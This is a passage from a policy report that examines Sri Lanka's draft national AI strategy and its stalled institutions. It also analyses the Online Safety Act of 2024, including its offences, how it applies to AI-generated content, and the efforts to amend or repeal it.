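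The draft strategy proposes a National Centre for AI (NCAI), a company that the Treasury would fund and a new Digital Transformation Agency would oversee. The NCAI would be responsible for the strategy, update it every year and work through an "AI lead" in each government agency. Weerasinghe's source in the Presidential Secretariat spoke of the NCAI as if it already employed scientists and engineers, but in the draft it is still a proposal.

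The NCAI would have both promoted AI and written policies for its responsible use. These jobs can conflict, because a body that the government judges by the number of systems it launches has a reason to write lenient policies. The draft also obliges the Data Protection Authority to align its rules on automated decisions with the wider AI framework, in a process run by whichever organisation leads the AI effort, so the regulator could end up deferring to the body that promotes AI.

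### Guidance first, rules later

On safety, the committee proposed to begin with a "minimal set of necessary safeguards" and add to them with experience. In the strategy's first year, these would mostly be guidance: a Responsible AI Framework of principles and good practice, written with the help of an expert council, and a government "playbook" on buying and using AI. State bodies such as hospitals could also test software with a local version of AI Verify, an open-source toolkit from Singapore.

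In the second and third years the government would write an AI Governance Framework, with closer oversight of riskier uses and less oversight of others. The hospital's software would probably count as risky. The committee wanted mandatory disclosure and explanations in "critical domains", and a human in the loop when necessary. After an assessment of whether organisations could comply, a roadmap would set out when each measure should begin and provide for enforcement and regular audits. Changes to existing laws would come from the fourth year onwards.

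Most of the risks the committee named come from ordinary automated systems and from the chatbots and image generators that had spread since 2022. The risks include bias, opaque decisions, loss of privacy, misleading synthetic content, copyright disputes, collusion between companies' pricing algorithms, lost jobs and environmental damage. The committee warned that regulation of harmful content must also protect freedom of expression.

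The draft's main text does not cover AI systems that escape human control or help people make weapons, and it sets no duties specific to the developers of the most capable models. It treats general-purpose AI mainly as a source of bad content and as something to build, with one annex proposing large language models in Sinhala and Tamil. Sri Lanka has little power over companies that train frontier models abroad, but it could set conditions on the models its ministries buy or prepare for criminals who use them. The draft's general principles on security do not include either measure.

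### The case for starting small

The committee argued that Sri Lanka used little AI and had little experience of governing it, so detailed rules would burden firms before anyone knew which problems mattered locally. It considered many of the broader risks poorly understood even in richer countries. It also feared that Sri Lanka would fall behind competitors at a time when the economy badly needed growth.

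The delays to the PDPA lend some support to this, since a comprehensive AI act might have met the same fate.

But those delays are also a reason to doubt the second half of the plan. The strategy starts with guidance and promises legislation in year four, so it depends on the government keeping to a timetable.

### Objections

Access Now (2025), an international digital rights organisation, sent the committee the most detailed criticism on 6 January 2025. It welcomed the principles but thought the goal of "rapid acceleration" was incompatible with them, and it wanted human rights added as a separate principle. Its best point is that the committee planned to pilot AI in health, education and public services in the first year, but the governance framework for those pilots would come a year or two later. Errors do the most damage in these areas, and the European Union's AI Act imposes some of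 its strictest duties there.

Access Now cited the Netherlands as an example of the risks. Software there that scored childcare benefit claims for fraud treated dual nationality as a warning sign. Officials wrongly accused thousands of families and demanded that they repay the money, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021. The case suggests that welfare is a poor choice for projects meant to produce quick results. Legislation may not be enough to prevent such harm, since the Netherlands had a working data protection law throughout.

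Access Now also asked for bans on some uses of AI, including indiscriminate biometric surveillance, autonomous lethal weapons and systems that decide on their own whether someone can get an essential service. The draft contains no bans, which matters for policing because, according to Weerasinghe's source, public safety projects would use "predictive policing", which estimates where crimes will happen or who will commit them. Access Now pointed to research that had found such systems biased and inaccurate. The draft's main text does not mention predictive policing, so people who read only that text in the consultation would not have known to object.

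Other proposals would cost less. Access Now wanted every public body to list its AI systems in a public register, as Helsinki and Amsterdam do, giving each system's purpose, developer and a contact for complaints. It also wanted people to have the right to refuse fully automated decisions with serious effects, but the amended PDPA still does not guarantee even a human review of such decisions.

The committee had also described public scepticism towards AI as a threat caused by a lack of understanding. Access Now replied that people may have good reasons to resist a system, and that officials should first ask whether anyone needs it. This seems right, and the committee's view of scepticism also conflicts with its own wish to give citizens a say.

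The draft partly answered these objections with promises of impact assessments throughout trials, reporting channels for citizens and stricter oversight of high-risk uses. A pilot can also be small enough to stop before it does much harm. However, the promises were not binding, and keeping them depended largely on bodies that did not yet exist.

In December 2025, Merl Chandana of LIRNEasia, a Colombo think tank, called the belief that Sri Lanka uses little AI "inaccurate". Chandana, who had served on one of the committee's sub-committees and spoke at the January consultation, said that health, transport, finance and retail companies were already integrating AI and that its risks were already present. If so, the argument for waiting is weaker than it looked in 2024, at least for the private sector. The comments are reproduced in LIRNEasia's *National AI Strategy Archives*, and Chandana gave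 no figures there on how widespread the use is.

### The new government starts again

At the January 2025 event, Weeraratne, the deputy minister, gave the keynote and Ranawana presented the strategy, according to the Ministry of Digital Economy's *Shaping Sri Lanka's AI Future*. The new government seemed ready to continue the work. In February its technology agency, ICTA (2025), announced an AI Advisory Committee to help implement the strategy, with Ranawana again as chair. Eight of the committee's 13 members had sat on the CFSAI.

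In June 2025 ICTA announced that it would dissolve the new committee after about four months and run the work itself for the time being (ICTA's *National AI Policy Development & Implementation to be Institutionalised within GovTech* (2025)). The work would later pass to GovTech, a state-owned body that carries out digital projects, and to a Digital Economy Authority, which would set policy and needed a new law. ICTA argued that AI affects every part of government and needs permanent staff and executives, which is a fair criticism of policy by volunteers. It said it would keep some of the experts as advisers.

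The first task on ICTA's list was "Formulation of the National AI & Data Strategy". In February the government had wanted to implement a strategy, but by June it was planning to write one. Biometric Update's *Sri Lanka emphasizes AI for digital economy growth* reported that month that Wijayasuriya, the president's adviser, also said a national AI policy was being drafted.

Smaller initiatives went ahead in the meantime:

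- In August 2025 the chairman of Sri Lanka Telecom spoke at the launch of an AI exhibition where the country announced a National AI Fund of Rs. 100 million, a fifteenth of the 2024 allocation (MEA Tech Watch's *Sri Lanka Launches Rs 100 Million National AI Fund* (2025)).
- The US embassy helped the University Grants Commission develop an AI policy framework for higher education, based on American expertise and standards (Daily FT's *US, Sri Lanka partner to advance American AI leadership in higher education* (2026)).
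- In July 2026 a National AI Institute was still "soon-to-be-established", with the telecom company SLT-Mobitel as a founding member (Daily FT's *SLT-Mobitel champions National AI Institute to power Sri Lanka's AI future* (2026)).

A "universal basic AI" pilot is at most under study, without a confirmed design or start date.

Legislation for the new institutions has been slow. On 8 June 2026, a year after ICTA's announcement, the Cabinet told the legal draftsman to prepare a Digital Economy Bill based on a concept paper (Daily FT's *Cabinet directs Legal Draftsman to prepare Digital Economy Bill* (2026)). The bill would create a framework with legal powers over digital policy, presumably including the planned authority. Xinhua's *Sri Lanka to draft digital economy bill to support digital transformation* (2026) listed policymaking, technology implementation, regulation and enforcement among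 its functions.

The Cabinet spokesman mentioned AI as an area for the framework to support, but the published summaries of the decision include no safeguards for it. The new framework could repeat the NCAI's combination of promoting AI and making the rules for it unless the drafters separate the two functions. The decision is only an instruction to draft, and much remains to be done before the framework becomes law.

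As of December 2026 the government does not appear to have adopted a final AI strategy, and "AI Sri Lanka 2028" is still a draft with two years left to run. A national governance framework was still among the expected themes of the country's AI Week that September, according to Lanka Newspapers' *Sri Lanka AI Week 2026 Sets Stage for Transforming Policy* (2026). That article is a news aggregator's preview and weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the other sources.

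### New Delhi, Geneva and Shanghai

The government has been more active abroad. President Dissanayake addressed the leaders' session of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026 and argued that AI must preserve languages and cultures. He proposed regional cooperation on affordable access, language datasets, training, and common tools for evaluation and security, and Sri Lanka joined the summit's declaration (Sri Lanka's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Sri Lanka Reaffirms Commitment to Responsible AI and Deepens Bilateral Engagements* (2026)).

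The proposal for common evaluation tools is the most useful of these for safety. Few countries in the region can afford to test advanced models on their own, and a shared programme would let a small regulator check a supplier's assurances. It would also build on the committee's plan to borrow Singapore's toolkit. In its account, the ministry does not identify any partners or funding.

In July Wijayasuriya called for "Sovereign AI" at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. According to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Sri Lanka marks high-level engagement at the World's largest AI Summits* (2026), he meant that countries should be able to use AI to suit their own priorities and languages without giving up their independence or sensitive data. This is hard for Sri Lanka, because its 2024 draft relies on foreign cloud companies for computing power and an Indian firm is to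 build its national digital ID.

A week later Weeraratne told a forum at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that developing countries should help write the rules for AI from the outset. He added that global safety regulations would mean little unless those countries also received the technical capacity to apply them. The CFSAI makes the same argument about enforcing rules within Sri Lanka.

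Sudusinghe (2026), in *Sri Lanka at WAIC 2026*, compared Weeraratne's speech with Xi Jinping's at the same conference and found that both supported inclusive governance and help for poorer countries. The similarity is weak evidence of Chinese influence, because Wijayasuriya had made much the same case at the UN, and Dissanayake had asked for affordable access and shared tools in India five months before.

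## The Online Safety Act, 2023 to 2026

Parliament passed the Online Safety Act (OSA) within four months of receiving the bill, whereas the AI strategy has been a draft since July 2024. The OSA makes certain online statements a crime and provides for an Online Safety Commission that can demand their removal. It took effect in February 2024. The present government has declined to implement it and says it is preparing a revised bill.

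Hiru News reported that President Wickremesinghe had told media executives he would bring in a law like Singapore's. His government published the bill in the Gazette in September 2023. Tiran Alles, the minister of public security, defended it as protection against online fraud, child abuse and data theft. According to Reuters' *Sri Lanka parliament passes bill to regulate online content* (2024), the government also wanted to deal with false statements that affect national security, and opposition politicians and activists feared this part most.

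### The Supreme Court and the vote

Opponents challenged the bill in the Supreme Court during the short period in which citizens can do so. The Sunday Times counted 45 petitions, and other outlets counted a few more. The petitioners named in Counterpoint's *Seventeen petitions have been filed against the Online Safety Bill* include the president of the Bar Association and Harini Amarasuriya, who was then an MP for the National People's Power (NPP) and became prime minister a year later.

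The Supreme Court's determination on the Online Safety Bill reached Parliament on 7 November 2023. Ada Derana's *SC conveys its determination on constitutionality of Online Safety Bill* (2023) lists 31 clauses that would need a two-thirds majority as drafted. If Parliament amended them as the Court directed, a simple majority would be enough.

On 22 January 2024 a parliamentary committee approved the bill, although opposition members wanted more time to study it (Parliament of Sri Lanka's *SOC on Media, Youth, Heritage and New Citizen approves the Online Safety* (2024)). MPs received the amendments the next morning, when the two-day debate began. They passed the bill on 24 January by 108 votes to 62 (NDTV's *Sri Lankan Parliament Approves Controversial Online Safety Bill*). This was short of 150 votes, or two-thirds of the 225 members, so the government had needed to make every change the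 Court required.

The Human Rights Commission of Sri Lanka, a state body, thought Parliament had not fully complied with the Court's determination. Its *Observations on the Online Safety Act, No. 9 of 2024* (2024), a letter to the Speaker dated 8 February, listed five sections that appeared to fall short. Two of its points rest on what it called the "spirit" of the Court's remarks. The judges had said that clauses on insulting religion and inciting mutiny went beyond online safety, and the Commission inferred that Parliament should have deleted them. The other three points are firmer because the Court had asked for specific wording on which courts would try contempt cases, a change to an example in the harassment section, and five separate exemptions from liability. Parliament made some of those exemptions depend on others, so an email service could lose protection that the Court had meant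 it to have.

The Speaker's Office had already rejected similar complaints from MPs. Its statement of 6 February, *Clarification on ill-informed and baseless reports* (2024), says that a government lawyer assured the house that the text contained all mandatory amendments, and that the Attorney General certified this. The statement shows that the Speaker relied on legal advice but does not establish that the advice was right. The government later undermined its own case with its July 2024 amendment bill, which would have changed or repealed all five sections on the Human Rights Commission's list.

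M. A. Sumanthiran, an opposition MP, petitioned the Supreme Court over the Speaker's certificate. Because the Online Safety Act had already been certified, his petition had little chance of success, and the Act stayed in force.

### False statements and section 12

The *Online Safety Act, No. 9 of 2024* defines a false statement as one that its maker knows or believes to be untrue and makes "especially with intent to deceive or mislead". The definition excludes cautions, opinions and imputations made in good faith.

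This seems to protect honest mistakes, but only those of the person who *made* the statement. The offences apply to anyone who *communicates* it, including by sharing or tagging. Someone who in good faith forwards a rumour that a stranger invented may therefore be communicating a false statement. A court might refuse to convict without proof that the sharer knew it was false, but section 12 does not expressly require that proof.

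Section 12, the broadest offence, covers anyone who communicates a false statement that endangers public order, public health or the country's security, or that stirs up "ill-will and hostility" between groups. Prosecutors do not have to show that anyone was harmed.

| Section | Offence | Maximum prison term | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | False statement that threatens security, health or order, or promotes ill-will | 5 years | Rs. 500,000 (about US$1,700) |
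| 14 | Provoking a riot by a false statement | 5 years, or 3 if no riot follows | Rs. 500,000 or 300,000 |
| 16 | Maliciously insulting a religion by a false statement | 3 years | Rs. 300,000 |
| 17 | Online cheating | 7 years | Rs. 700,000 |
| 18 | Cheating by pretending to be someone else | 3 years | Rs. 300,000 |
| 19 | False statement meant to cause mutiny or public alarm that leads to offences | 7 years | Rs. 700,000 |
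| 20 | Publishing private information to harass someone | 5 years, doubled for repeat offenders | Rs. 500,000, doubled for repeat offenders |
| 21(2) | Publishing abusive or pornographic material relating to a child | 20 years | Rs. 1 million |
| 22 | Making or altering a bot to commit an offence under the Act | 5 years | Rs. 500,000 |

Courts can impose both prison and a fine for all of these offences except a first offence under section 20, for which they must choose one. The offences are bailable, and the police generally need a warrant to arrest a suspect.

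### One Facebook post

Suppose a Facebook user posts a forged letter stating that a local doctor gives children expired vaccines. The doctor can complain to the Online Safety Commission with a link to the post, and must send copies of the complaint to the user and Facebook where possible. If the Commission finds enough material, it investigates and gives the user a chance to respond. It can then send a notice, even through the user's Facebook account, giving the user 24 hours to stop the letter from circulating.

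If the post stays up, the Commission sends a notice to Facebook, which has another 24 hours to remove it or block it in Sri Lanka. If Facebook also does nothing, the Commission can go to a magistrate, who may issue a conditional order. The user or Facebook then has two weeks to comply or contest the order, and the magistrate must finish any inquiry within two weeks of starting it. Anyone who disobeys the order faces up to five years in prison or a fine of up to Rs. 2 million, and the magistrate can have the page blocked.

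Until the case reaches the magistrate, the Commission alone decides whether the letter is false. A user faces no penalty just for ignoring its notice, but Facebook could become liable for what its users post, because platforms lose their normal protection from that liability if they fail to comply with the Act. Facebook would therefore have a strong reason to delete the letter at the first notice, and to delete a true story even when the notice about it is doubtful.

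The doctor could also apply directly to the magistrate, even if nobody has appointed a Commission.

Platforms would also have to register with the Commission and follow its codes of practice. If a page carries three or more statements that magistrates have issued final orders to remove, the Commission can make it a "declared online location" for up to two years. The page must then display a warning, and platforms must keep paid content off it. The Commission can also require a platform to block fake accounts and bots. Defying a magistrate's order on those accounts carries up to seven years in prison or a fine of Rs. 10 million, and company directors can be liable unless they prove they did not know or took proper care. The Asia Internet Coalition, which includes Google and Meta, called the bill "unworkable" before it passed, according to The News' *Sri Lanka passes tough social media law*.

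### AI-generated content

The Act never mentions AI, but it covers much of what people make with it. Images and sounds count as statements, and the Act lists "generating" as a way of communicating them. A person who posts a cloned voice of a general announcing a coup, knowing it to be fake, is as liable as someone who types the same lie. The Act defines a "bot" as any program made to run automated tasks, which is wide enough to include an AI agent. The bot offence requires an intention to spread unlawful statements, so a company that only builds a general-purpose model would not commit it.

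The Act does not cover a false statement if nobody knows it is false. If a chatbot generates a false criminal record for a real person, nobody made that statement believing it to be untrue. The chatbot's provider is probably not an "internet intermediary" for that answer either, because the definition concerns material from third parties.

It is less clear whether the Act covers sexual deepfakes. Section 20 makes it an offence to publish private information, including images that someone could expect to remain private. A fabricated nude is arguably not private information, since the scene never happened. A court could read the section more broadly, particularly if the creator started from a private photograph. The Act does not require labels on synthetic media.

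### The critics, and the case for some regulation

The most detailed legal criticism comes from the International Commission of Jurists (ICJ), a Geneva-based organisation of judges and lawyers. In *Observations, Comments, and Recommendations on the Online Safety Act, 2024* (2025), it argued that section 12 is too vague for people to know what they may say. International law requires states to prohibit incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence, but promoting "ill-will" is a much lower threshold. The ICJ also considered prison sentences for speech generally incompatible with free expression, and wanted courts to approve every content removal in advance.

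The Global Network Initiative (GNI), whose members include technology companies, academics and civil society groups, asked for repeal and a new drafting process in *GNI Recommendations on the Online Safety Act and the Need for Repeal* (2025). If section 12 was kept, GNI wanted it to apply only where there was demonstrable and imminent physical harm, with an explicit exception for satire. In *What to do about Online Safety Act?* (2025), Rohan Samarajiva, who founded the think tank LIRNEasia, and Sachini Ranasinghe, a researcher there, wanted the section deleted.

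Sri Lanka's anti-Muslim violence of 2018 is a serious argument for a law on dangerous falsehoods. A Facebook rumour that a Muslim restaurant was putting sterilisation pills in food helped to set it off. But section 14 already covers people who provoke a riot by lying, so Parliament could delete section 12 and keep section 14. GNI would also repeal sections 14 to 17, which it describes as offences of religious insult. That is a poor description of section 14 and wrong for section 17, which punishes fraud.

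GNI also objected that the president appoints the Online Safety Commission "without effective checks". That was a fair criticism of the original bill, and Amarasuriya had made it in the Supreme Court. But the final Act requires the Constitutional Council, a body of politicians and outsiders that vets senior appointments, to approve the members. The president still chooses the nominees and the chair, and can suspend a member before a hearing without asking the Council.

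Another complaint concerns privacy. *Sri Lanka's Online Safety Act*, a review on the GNI website of the Act's first year, says the Act cannot be reconciled with the data protection law. The experts who assist the Commission can demand, without a warrant, records of who contacted whom. The OSA has a clause giving it priority over all other legislation, and the data protection law has its own priority clause, which takes effect in January 2027. If the two laws conflict, judges may have to decide which prevails.

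The Human Rights Commission accepts that protecting vulnerable users may require regulation. In its *Statement on the Freedom of Expression and Online Safety in Sri Lanka* (2026), it described commentary on women in political office as often harmful, but thought this needed long-term social measures rather than criminal law. It mainly objected that the OSA repeats colonial-era offences and neglects phishing, spyware and hacking.

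The ICJ would put online sexual harassment in the ordinary Penal Code, where defendants have established safeguards. That would deal with punishment, but a woman whose former partner has posted her photographs also needs them taken down quickly, and may need to find out who runs an anonymous account. The OSA's court orders are useful for this, though careless drafting weakens one of them. Section 26 lets a victim ask a court to identify an anonymous poster, but read literally, it allows the court to agree only if the poster's interests outweigh the victim's, which is presumably the reverse of what the drafters meant.

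### A law in force without a Commission

No president appears to have appointed the Online Safety Commission, though the evidence is indirect. The government halted implementation of the Act in January 2025, and the ICJ and the Human Rights Commission describe police action and complaints by politicians but no notices from the Online Safety Commission. The Online Safety Commission should have issued its first codes of practice by February 2026.

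The offences do not depend on the Commission, and the Act contains no delayed start date. The ICJ reported that police made the first arrest in February 2024, of someone accused of running online smear campaigns against the government on a politician's instructions. Officials and members of parliament had also invoked the Act against people they accused of spreading false or derogatory statements. The ICJ gave no total for prosecutions and mentioned no convictions.

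In February 2026 the Human Rights Commission criticised the police for summoning Tharindu Jayawardena, a journalist, over allegedly defamatory remarks about corruption. Defamation has not been a crime in Sri Lanka since 2002. In its statement, the Commission did not attribute the summons to the OSA, so the case is weak evidence of how the police use the Act. But the Commission also asked the Ministry of Justice for a moratorium on the Act until its repeal, which suggests it did not think the government's promises were enough to stop the Act being used.

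### Amend, revise or repeal

Wickremesinghe's government published its amendment bill at the end of July 2024. The Gazette of Sri Lanka's *Online Safety (Amendment)* (2024) would have repealed the sections on religious insult and mutiny, excluded good-faith metaphors from the definition of "false statement", and required warrants for some searches. It would also have created an offence, punishable by two to ten years in prison, of publishing abusive or pornographic images, audio or video "relating to a person" without consent. That wording would probably cover sexual deepfakes.

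Platforms would have gained the most from the bill. They would have kept their immunity even if they breached the Act, and could initially have written their own codes of practice. The bill also changed the Commission's removal notices to platforms into requests, but kept the sentence requiring platforms to comply within 24 hours. It did not change section 12.

Opponents challenged this bill too. The Parliament of Sri Lanka's *Petitions filed at the Supreme Court in respect of the Bill* (2024) records two petitions by early September. The bill had not become law when Dissanayake won the presidency and dissolved Parliament later that month.

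The NPP's manifesto had promised to amend the Act "by removing restrictions on freedom of expression", as Samarajiva and Ranasinghe noted. In January 2025 Weeraratne, the deputy minister, said the government would not implement the Act in its original form and would amend it after consultation (Tennekoon, *Online Safety Act enforcement halted*, 2025). The same month Dissanayake said amendments would soon reach Parliament, according to Lanka Sara's *Online Safety Act to be Amended* (2025). The call for public comments came only on 13 August. The ICJ complained that the process involved written submissions but no meetings with the groups affected.

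Ravi Karunanayake, an opposition MP, had meanwhile proposed abolishing the Act and its regulations without replacing them. His private member's bill, *Online Safety (Repeal)* (2025), had its second reading on 23 June 2026 and then went to a standing committee, according to Verité Research's *Parliament for Breakfast* (2026). An earlier Daily Mirror headline, *Online Safety Bill to be repealed this month*, had announced a repeal that did not happen that month.

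Later that week, Dissanayake told Parliament during a debate on drug trafficking that the government would not enforce the existing Act. Citizen News' *President Announces Plans to Revise Online Safety Act* reported that he was preparing new legislation, a "revised version" that would protect freedom of expression. Lanka Newspapers' *President Dissanayake Confirms Online Safety Act to Be Scrapped and Replaced* (2026) reported that the new legislation would replace the Act completely rather than amend it.

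The president's statement does not suspend the act, so the doctor in the Facebook example could still ask a magistrate for an order. As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have published its bill, and Karunanayake's bill does not appear to have passed.

### Children and social media

Faiszer Musthapha, another opposition MP, proposed a private member's bill in 2026 to restrict social media for children under 16. In a 30 June article summarised in LIRNEasia's *Online Safety*, Ranasinghe questioned whether this was the right solution and whether Sri Lanka had done the groundwork. One obvious difficulty is that platforms would have to check the ages of adults too, which could mean collecting identity documents or face scans. The planned digital ID might eventually provide a simpler check, but there is still no date from which people can use the data protection law to have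 such records erased.

In October 2026 the government announced its own child-protection law, which Lanka Newspapers' *Sri Lanka Moves to Shield Children from Social Media Dangers* (2026) described as a legal framework against the online exploitation of minors. The government does not appear to have published that bill either. Meanwhile, the OSA's section on child abuse remains in force alongside the older Penal Code offences it largely repeats. Karunanayake's repeal would remove the OSA section and leave the Penal Code offences in place.
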